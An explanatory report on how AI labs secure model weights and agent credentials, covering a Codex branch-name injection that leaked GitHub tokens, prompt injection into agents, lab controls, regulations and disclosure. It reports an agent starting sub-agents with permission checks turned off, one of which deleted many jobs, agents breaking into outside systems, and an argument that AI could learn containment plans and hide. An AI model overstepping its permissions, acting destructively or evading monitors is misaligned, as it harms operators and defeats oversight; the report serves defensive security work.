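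TechRadar's *Not just development tools* describes how an attacker could steal GitHub tokens by hiding a command in the name of a branch, which is a separate line of work within a repository. Special characters that look like ordinary spaces helped conceal the command, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Could Allow GitHub Token Theft* (2026). If the attacker made the malicious branch the repository's default, people who used it could become victims immediately.

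OpenAI learned of the flaw on 16 December 2025, released a first fix within a week and made further improvements by late January. It added stricter checks on input and tighter controls on tokens.

An employee's security key couldn't have prevented this, because Codex already had the token. The token expired quickly, which limited what a thief could do with one copy. But a malicious branch could expose a new token each time someone ran a task on it, so OpenAI also had to fix how Codex handled branch names. SecurityWeek quotes BeyondTrust's description of coding agents as "live execution environments with access to sensitive credentials".

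### The credentials Cloudflare forgot

Cloudflare's security keys stopped phishers in 2022, and the company contained the attack on two employee accounts that followed the breach at Okta in October 2023. However, the Okta attackers had also obtained one access token and the credentials of three service accounts. Cloudflare failed to rotate these (replace them and cancel the old ones) because it wrongly believed they were unused.

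About four weeks later, attackers used the stolen credentials to enter Cloudflare's internal wiki, its bug database and the system that held its source code. Cloudflare noticed the intrusion on 23 November and published an account the following February. It reported no effect on customer data, but it replaced more than 5,000 credentials as a precaution.

The attackers didn't have to get past anyone's security key, because service accounts logged in without a person touching one. Tokens that lasted an hour would have expired long before mid-November, even if Cloudflare had forgotten about them. A lab should also delete any credential that seems unused. If a program does depend on it, the lab will find out quickly, and repairing that program is much easier than cleaning up after an intruder.

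### What software can use instead of a key

Several controls together can do part of a security key's job. Suppose that a training job needs to read a dataset:

1. When the machine starts, its security chip records a hash of the software that it loads.
2. The lab's identity service sends the machine a random challenge. The chip signs the challenge and the record with a private key that never leaves it. This is attestation of the machine.
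3. The identity service checks the signature, compares the software with an approved list, and asks the system that assigns jobs which one is running there.
4. It then issues a token that names the job, the storage service where the token is valid, the permitted action and an expiry time one hour away.
5. The storage service checks all of this, and also checks that the request comes from a machine with the right private key.

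The third and fourth steps give the job a workload identity. The job can log in because of what it is and where it is running, so nobody has to store a password in its settings. It requests a new token before the old one expires.

| Control | Closest feature of a security key | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Private key in the machine's chip | Private key that never leaves the device | Malware on the machine can request signatures at any time |
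| Token valid for one service | Origin binding | A service that doesn't check may accept the wrong token |
| Token that expires quickly | Challenge that works for one login | A thief can use the token until it expires |
| Workload identity | Registration of a key to an account | Anyone who controls the program has its identity |
| Attestation of the machine | Certificate that identifies the key's make | Approved software can still have flaws |
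| Narrow permissions | None | An attacker can do whatever the job is allowed to do |

The match with origin binding is good but incomplete. A security key refuses to sign for the wrong address, whereas a program might send its token to a fake storage service, which could then pass it to the real one. The final check in the example stops the fake service from using the token, because it doesn't have the machine's private key. Many tokens lack this protection and work for anyone who holds them.

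Short token lifetimes reduce the damage from theft. A token stolen at a random point in its life has, on average, half of that life left, which is 30 minutes for an hour-long token and 45 days for a 90-day one. The difference matters because stolen data often takes time to reach the people who use it. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined data that malware had taken from 5,871 computers and counted the login tokens for AI accounts that hadn't expired by the day the data appeared on Telegram. But 30 minutes at 1 gigabit per second is enough to copy about 11% of a 2-terabyte model, so short lifetimes don't replace limits on output.

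Narrow permissions can be difficult to apply to code. Plumb explains that a company can give an app access to selected GitHub repositories, allow it to read but not write, and use tokens that expire after an hour. However, read permission covers a whole repository, so an agent that needs one folder can read the rest too. OpenAI and many other companies keep many projects in a single repository, called a monorepo, partly so that engineers and agents can work across all the code.

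Erik Avakian, a former chief information security officer for Pennsylvania, told Plumb that code with different trust requirements may not belong in the same monorepo. A lab could therefore keep its most valuable training methods in a separate repository. Agents would be less useful there if they couldn't see the related code, and engineers would have to keep the two repositories compatible. Separating the code is still worth doing for a small amount of very sensitive code.

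Avakian also recommends giving agents their own identities instead of letting them use an employee's. The lab could then cancel an agent's access without locking out the employee, and could tell from its logs which of them did what. He advises security teams to start by asking which credential the agent uses, what it can read and write, and which other systems it can reach.

Machine credentials have no equivalent of the user presence test. The chip and the identity service can prove which program is making a request, but not that anyone wants the request carried out. AI agents worsen this gap because an attacker can put instructions in a document or web page that the agent may follow. If it does, the agent uses its own valid token from an approved machine and passes every check in the table.

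### When should an agent's action need a person's key?

A lab can restore the missing test by requiring an employee to touch a security key before an agent takes certain actions. This works for only a few actions. If an engineer's agents made 200 requests a day and each took 30 seconds to read, reading them would take 100 minutes a day. If one request in 10,000 was harmful, the engineer would see one about every 50 working days, and most people would have stopped reading the requests by then.

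People don't always answer even simple login prompts carefully. In Google's 2019 study, hired attackers got past about one in ten prompts on users' phones, although some victims may have been deceived rather than careless. An agent's requests are harder to judge than a login prompt because the approver has to understand what a command will do.

The best candidates for a touch are rare actions that are hard to reverse:

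- copying weights or sending other confidential data out of the lab's systems
- giving an agent new permissions or connecting it to another service
- putting code into use on systems that can reach the weights
- turning off monitoring or changing the limits on the agent itself

An agent should need two people's security keys to copy a whole model, as an engineer would. Running tests in an isolated workspace shouldn't require anyone to touch a key. Opening a pull request shouldn't either, since GitHub can require someone to review the change before it takes effect. Reading code is harder to classify, because a leak can't be undone but an agent may read thousands of files in a day. Limiting which files the agent has permission to read is therefore a better control than asking someone to touch a key each time.

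The service that carries out an agent's action should request the employee's approval and write the description of the action, because an agent following an attacker's instructions could describe an upload of the training code as a routine backup. The service can show the actual files, their size and their destination, and tie the signature to those details, as it would for an engineer's request. The employee should touch the security key on a computer that the agent doesn't control.

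An employee could also approve a whole task with one touch. For example, the approval might let an agent use three named datasets and 500 hours of computing time until 6 p.m. The identity service would put those limits into the agent's tokens, so the agent could work without further prompts. Nobody would review what it did within the limits, so the lab would have to set them low enough that it could tolerate a mistake.

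A lab can test whether its approvers still read the requests by occasionally sending a fake harmful one that the system would never carry out. Daily tests would annoy people, but a few a month across a team would be enough to reveal a serious problem. If the team approved 10 out of 50 fakes, the lab could expect it to miss a fifth of real harmful requests that were equally easy to recognize. Cutting the number of requests would help for longer than telling people to concentrate, which would probably work for a week or two.

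## What do AI labs and security standards now require?

The US government defines phishing-resistant login precisely but requires it mainly for its own systems. AI labs set their own login rules. Anthropic has published a list of ten security controls that includes hardware security keys. Other labs have described their controls more vaguely, and outsiders can check very little of what any lab claims.

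### NIST's definition and the federal rule

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the technical standards that US federal agencies follow. The 2025 revision of its login standard, SP 800-63B, calls a login phishing-resistant if the protocol stops an impostor website from getting secrets or usable responses, without relying on the user to be careful. One-time codes don't qualify because a user can type them into any page. A protocol can qualify by tying its response to the website's name, as WebAuthn does, or to the encrypted connection, as Channel ID did before Chrome dropped it.

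NIST sorts logins into three authenticator assurance levels (AALs):

| Level | What the user needs | Phishing resistance | Synced passkeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL1 | One factor, such as a password | Not required | Allowed |
| AAL2 | Two factors | The website must offer it | Allowed |
| AAL3 | Two factors, including a private key that can't leave its hardware | Required | Not allowed |

Under AAL2, a website must offer a phishing-resistant login method but doesn't have to require it, so most of its users may still log in with codes or keep them as a fallback. A lab should therefore require AAL3 for any account that could be used to reach the weights. Synced passkeys don't meet AAL3 because their private keys can be copied to other devices.

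In January 2022, the White House budget office told federal agencies to require phishing-resistant login for employees, contractors and partners by the end of September 2024. NIST kept the requirement in the 2025 revision of its digital identity guidelines. The requirement doesn't apply to a private lab's own systems, even if the lab sells its models to the government.

### European and Californian rules on weights

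The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models. Companies that sign it must specify which attackers they intend to stop, keep a register of every copy of their unreleased weights, and give access only to the people and software that need it. They must enforce these limits with multi-factor authentication and review them at least every six months. The code also calls for background checks on employees and contractors who could access the weights. Companies may use other measures that achieve the same aims.

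The code doesn't require the second factor to resist phishing, so passcodes sent by text message would satisfy its wording. They would be a poor choice for a frontier lab, since hired attackers got past them about a quarter of the time in Google's 2019 study. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a hypothetical developer might turn the chapter into a company policy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, left some sections as placeholders for each developer to fill in.

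California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large AI developers to publish how they try to prevent public safety risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). They must describe how they protect unreleased weights, but the law doesn't prescribe a method. Anthropic had earlier argued that lying about compliance with one's own framework should be explicitly illegal. SB 53 bans materially false statements of this kind, with fines of up to $1 million.

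The law also requires companies to report serious incidents to the state. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, which described the bill before it passed, gave weight leaks as an example and put the deadline at 15 days, or 24 hours in urgent cases. But the final law counts unauthorized access to weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. A lab might not have to report that a spy copied its model, and it doesn't have to report every takeover of an employee account.

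### Anthropic's ten controls

Anthropic has a set of protections called ASL-3 for models that could seriously help someone cause a catastrophe. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists ten of its security controls. One is hardware security keys, which Anthropic describes as "hardware tokens bound to specific domains".

Several of the other controls address attacks that a key doesn't stop:

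- **Stolen sessions.** Privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. Anthropic also rejects sensitive operations that come from outside approved network locations, so that a stolen token is useless on an attacker's own computer.
- **Malware.** Employees' devices run only software that Anthropic has approved. Only approved company devices can log in to systems that contain weights.
- **A captured employee account.** A second employee must approve requests for access to the weights.
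- **Copying the files.** Network limits slow large transfers, and cloud rules prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the protected area.

The remaining controls separate networks of different sensitivity and search combined logs for unusual activity.

Hourly logins are much stricter than NIST's AAL3, which allows 12-hour sessions. Session riding would still work, but it requires malware on an employee's laptop, which Anthropic's rule against unapproved software is meant to prevent.

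The appendix doesn't specify what happens when someone loses every key, or whether any account can log in without one. Attackers usually exploit account recovery and logins that don't require a key, so the list alone doesn't show how well the keys work at Anthropic.

Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop criminals, hacktivists, corporate spies and "unsophisticated insiders". The standard doesn't cover state attackers with new kinds of attack or "sophisticated insiders". The latter include anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access, so an engineer can count as one without any special skill. The two-person rule might still stop such an engineer, but Anthropic doesn't promise that it would.

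Anthropic's *Frontier model security*, an early policy post, called for two-party control of all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models. The February list applies the rule more narrowly, to weights and "other sensitive resources". This is more practical, since requiring a second person for every routine change would slow down the whole company.

### What changed at Anthropic during 2026

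In early April, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defenses. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It reduced the number of people and programs that can use systems holding weights or customer data without requesting access each time. Its computing clusters now block outbound traffic by default, and its internal services have to verify each other's identity.

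These are sensible priorities because they limit what an attacker can do with a stolen login or machine credential. But Anthropic doesn't reveal how many accounts still have standing access. A cut from 1,000 accounts to 50 would matter far more than a cut to 900.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on Anthropic's next risk report, found the same ten controls in it. Anthropic acknowledged that neither it nor any other frontier developer could stop the most capable state attackers. It expects the problem to get harder, partly because it is closing the easier ways to misuse or copy its models. A rival that can no longer train on Claude's answers has more reason to steal the weights.

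The August report also described an April incident in which contractors at outside data-labeling companies exploited a weakness in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a machine credential that lets software use a model. The key gave them access to several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, which was exposed for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, so nearly all the exposure came before Anthropic knew about it. The contractors didn't reach any weights. Requiring the contractors to log in with security keys wouldn't have helped, because the API key worked without one.

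Roughly 50,000 people outside Anthropic used its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, after outside vendors had vetted them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They could use the models but not copy the weights. A lab can't personally know this many account holders, so it has to limit what each account can reach.

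Anthropic requires vendors that store or host its data or infrastructure to have a documented security program, undergo independent audits and hold recognized certifications, according to its public summary of its voluntary commitments, updated in July. The summary doesn't specify whether the vendors' staff must use hardware keys.

Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and worrying behavior by human or AI insiders. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi (2026) thought the company had made only marginal progress toward this and related goals. One incident in the August report supports that view. An employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a very sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, which Anthropic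 discovered because the jobs were missing.

### OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the company's security strategy in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The four priorities in Brockman, in *The Defender's Window*, are:

1. Use AI models to find and fix flaws in code before it goes into use.
2. Use AI to sort security alerts and respond quickly, with people making the most important decisions.
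3. Have AI continuously look for ways to attack OpenAI's own systems, such as accounts with too many permissions.
4. Strengthen basic controls, including isolated networks and giving each account only the access it needs.

The third priority could be especially useful against social engineering. If an AI system finds that a recruiter's account can open research code, OpenAI can remove that access before anyone tricks the recruiter. The fourth includes designing systems so that a catastrophe would require several independent controls to fail at once.

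Brockman doesn't mention hardware keys, two-person approval, limits on how much data can leave, or contractors. His post is mostly advice for other companies, so it is weak evidence about whether OpenAI uses these controls. An older OpenAI post, *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), is more specific. Several people had to approve access to the storage that holds research weights, and the research network could connect only to approved internet destinations.

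Google's rule that all employees must use a security key is stricter than anything about logins in its AI safety policy. That policy, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), matches dangerous abilities with levels on RAND's scale of security levels. It recommends about SL2 for models that could substantially help with biological weapons, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Separately, Google's infrastructure overview describes two-party approval for some administrator actions.

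| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware keys | Listed among its ten controls | Not mentioned by Brockman | Required for the whole workforce |
| Multi-party authorization | A second employee approves access to weights | Several people approve access to weight storage (2024) | Two people approve some administrators' actions |
| Output limits | Limits on transfer rates; clusters block outbound traffic by default | Approved destinations only (2024); no rate given | Only indirectly, through RAND's levels |
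| Contractors | Security terms for vendors that hold data; keys not mentioned | Not mentioned by Brockman | Must use keys issued by Google |

A lab may well use a control that it hasn't mentioned. It may also mention one that works badly.

Meta and xAI describe their security in general terms. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promises to limit access to high-risk models to a core research team and protect them from hacking and theft. In its August 2025 framework, xAI states that its security is good enough to stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing its critical model information. An outsider can't tell from either statement whether a deceived employee could hand over a login that reaches the weights.

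METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies and finds that they all include protecting model weights. This promise is broad enough that a company can make it sincerely and still accept one-time codes.

### How far along are the labs?

Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, said in *Security*, a talk published on 30 May 2025, that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving solidly toward SL3. She thought a few very advanced labs might be starting on parts of SL4, while others were much further behind.

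Thiergart called this a personal estimate that no lab had stated publicly, and didn't explain how she made it. She had some basis for it, because the task force included about 40 people from across the industry. But the estimate is 18 months old, and the labs have since faced much more capable AI hackers.

Anthropic's own documents suggest that the estimate was reasonable and that the company had only part of SL3. It has several controls that RAND introduces at that level, such as requiring a second person to approve access to the weights. However, SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, and Anthropic's February report excludes the employees with the most access.

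Thiergart also mentioned that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. This would fall well short of RAND's SL3, under which labs should stop employees from making their own copies. A login key offers little protection if an attacker can steal a laptop that holds the weights or infect it with malware.

### What an outsider can check

Outsiders can't see a lab's list of accounts, so they have to rely on assessors the lab lets in. Anthropic hires independent assessors to test its security and makes their documents available through its Trust Center. It has tried to broadly align its program for securing model weights with well-known standards, including SOC 2 Type 2, an audit in which an accounting firm checks over several months whether a company's controls work as described. A company that promises only "multi-factor authentication" could pass such an audit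 with one-time codes.

Anthropic also holds a certificate for ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI systems. The certificate is worth having, but it doesn't test whether an attacker can trick the company's helpdesk.

Audits can also miss rare exceptions because auditors often test a sample. Suppose that a lab has 5,000 accounts and 20 of them, or 0.4%, still accept a code. If an auditor checks 60 accounts at random, the chance of missing all 20 is about

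$$(1-0.004)^{60}\approx 79\%$$

An attacker needs only one of those accounts. The auditor should instead get the complete list of accounts from the login system and search it for every one with a weaker login method. That would probably take less time than checking 60 accounts by hand.

Anthropic has given outside reviewers deeper access. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. For another review, Anthropic gave METR five passages it had redacted from the public version of a report, along with unpublished evidence about how much AI was speeding up research. Neither exercise tested employee logins or weight security, but a lab could give outsiders similar access to test both.

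Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic as well. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture have "employee-like access" to the company's models in order to evaluate them. To test the login rules, a lab would need to give outside testers an ordinary employee's credentials and have them try to reach the weights, as RAND recommends at SL3. It would also need to let them call the helpdesk and pretend to have lost both keys.

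Politicians have had less success getting answers. After Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests, members of Congress asked the company for details. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office called the company's unwillingness to provide the requested information "deeply concerning" and asked whether it would publish METR's findings in full. A company can reasonably withhold some security details from a public letter, but it has less reason to refuse a confidential briefing.

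### Should labs publish their security details?

Anthropic said it redacted parts of its first risk report in 2025 because some passages could have made misuse easier and others were commercially sensitive without enough public benefit to justify releasing them. The August 2026 report went further by redacting caveats about six of its ten security controls without identifying the six. If the caveats were spread at random, there would be a 60% chance that one of them concerned the hardware keys. Readers can't tell whether such a caveat would be trivial or would exempt half the staff from using the keys.

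Concern about publishing has grown because AI models can read everything a lab releases. *The operational security failure in Anthropic's RSP v3*, a forum post, argues that Anthropic should stop publishing its security protocols because future AI systems will train on them. A dangerous system could then learn how its developer plans to contain it, and might hide so well that nobody would realize it was time to stop publishing. Anthropic partly accepts this reasoning. It left specific weaknesses in its agent monitoring out of the August report to keep them out of search results and training data.

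But outsiders can challenge a lab's security commitments only if they can read them. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* used the company's published policy to argue that its weights could be only as safe as the cloud providers that host them. Anthropic had committed to resist corporate spies, and the post argued that this included spies at those providers. The post could identify a likely gap from public information but couldn't test it, as the "probably" in its title reflects.

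Disclosure can also prompt other companies to look for the same problem. According to the congressional letter, the first of Anthropic's incidents happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

A lab can safely discuss its use of security keys, because their design is an open standard and a phisher who knows how origin binding works still can't make a key sign for the wrong address. But a list of employees exempt from using keys would be very useful to that phisher. A lab could publish its rule on key use and the results of outside tests, and show the list of exemptions only to its auditors. It could also publish how many accounts still accept a weaker login, which would give it a good reason to reduce that number to zero.
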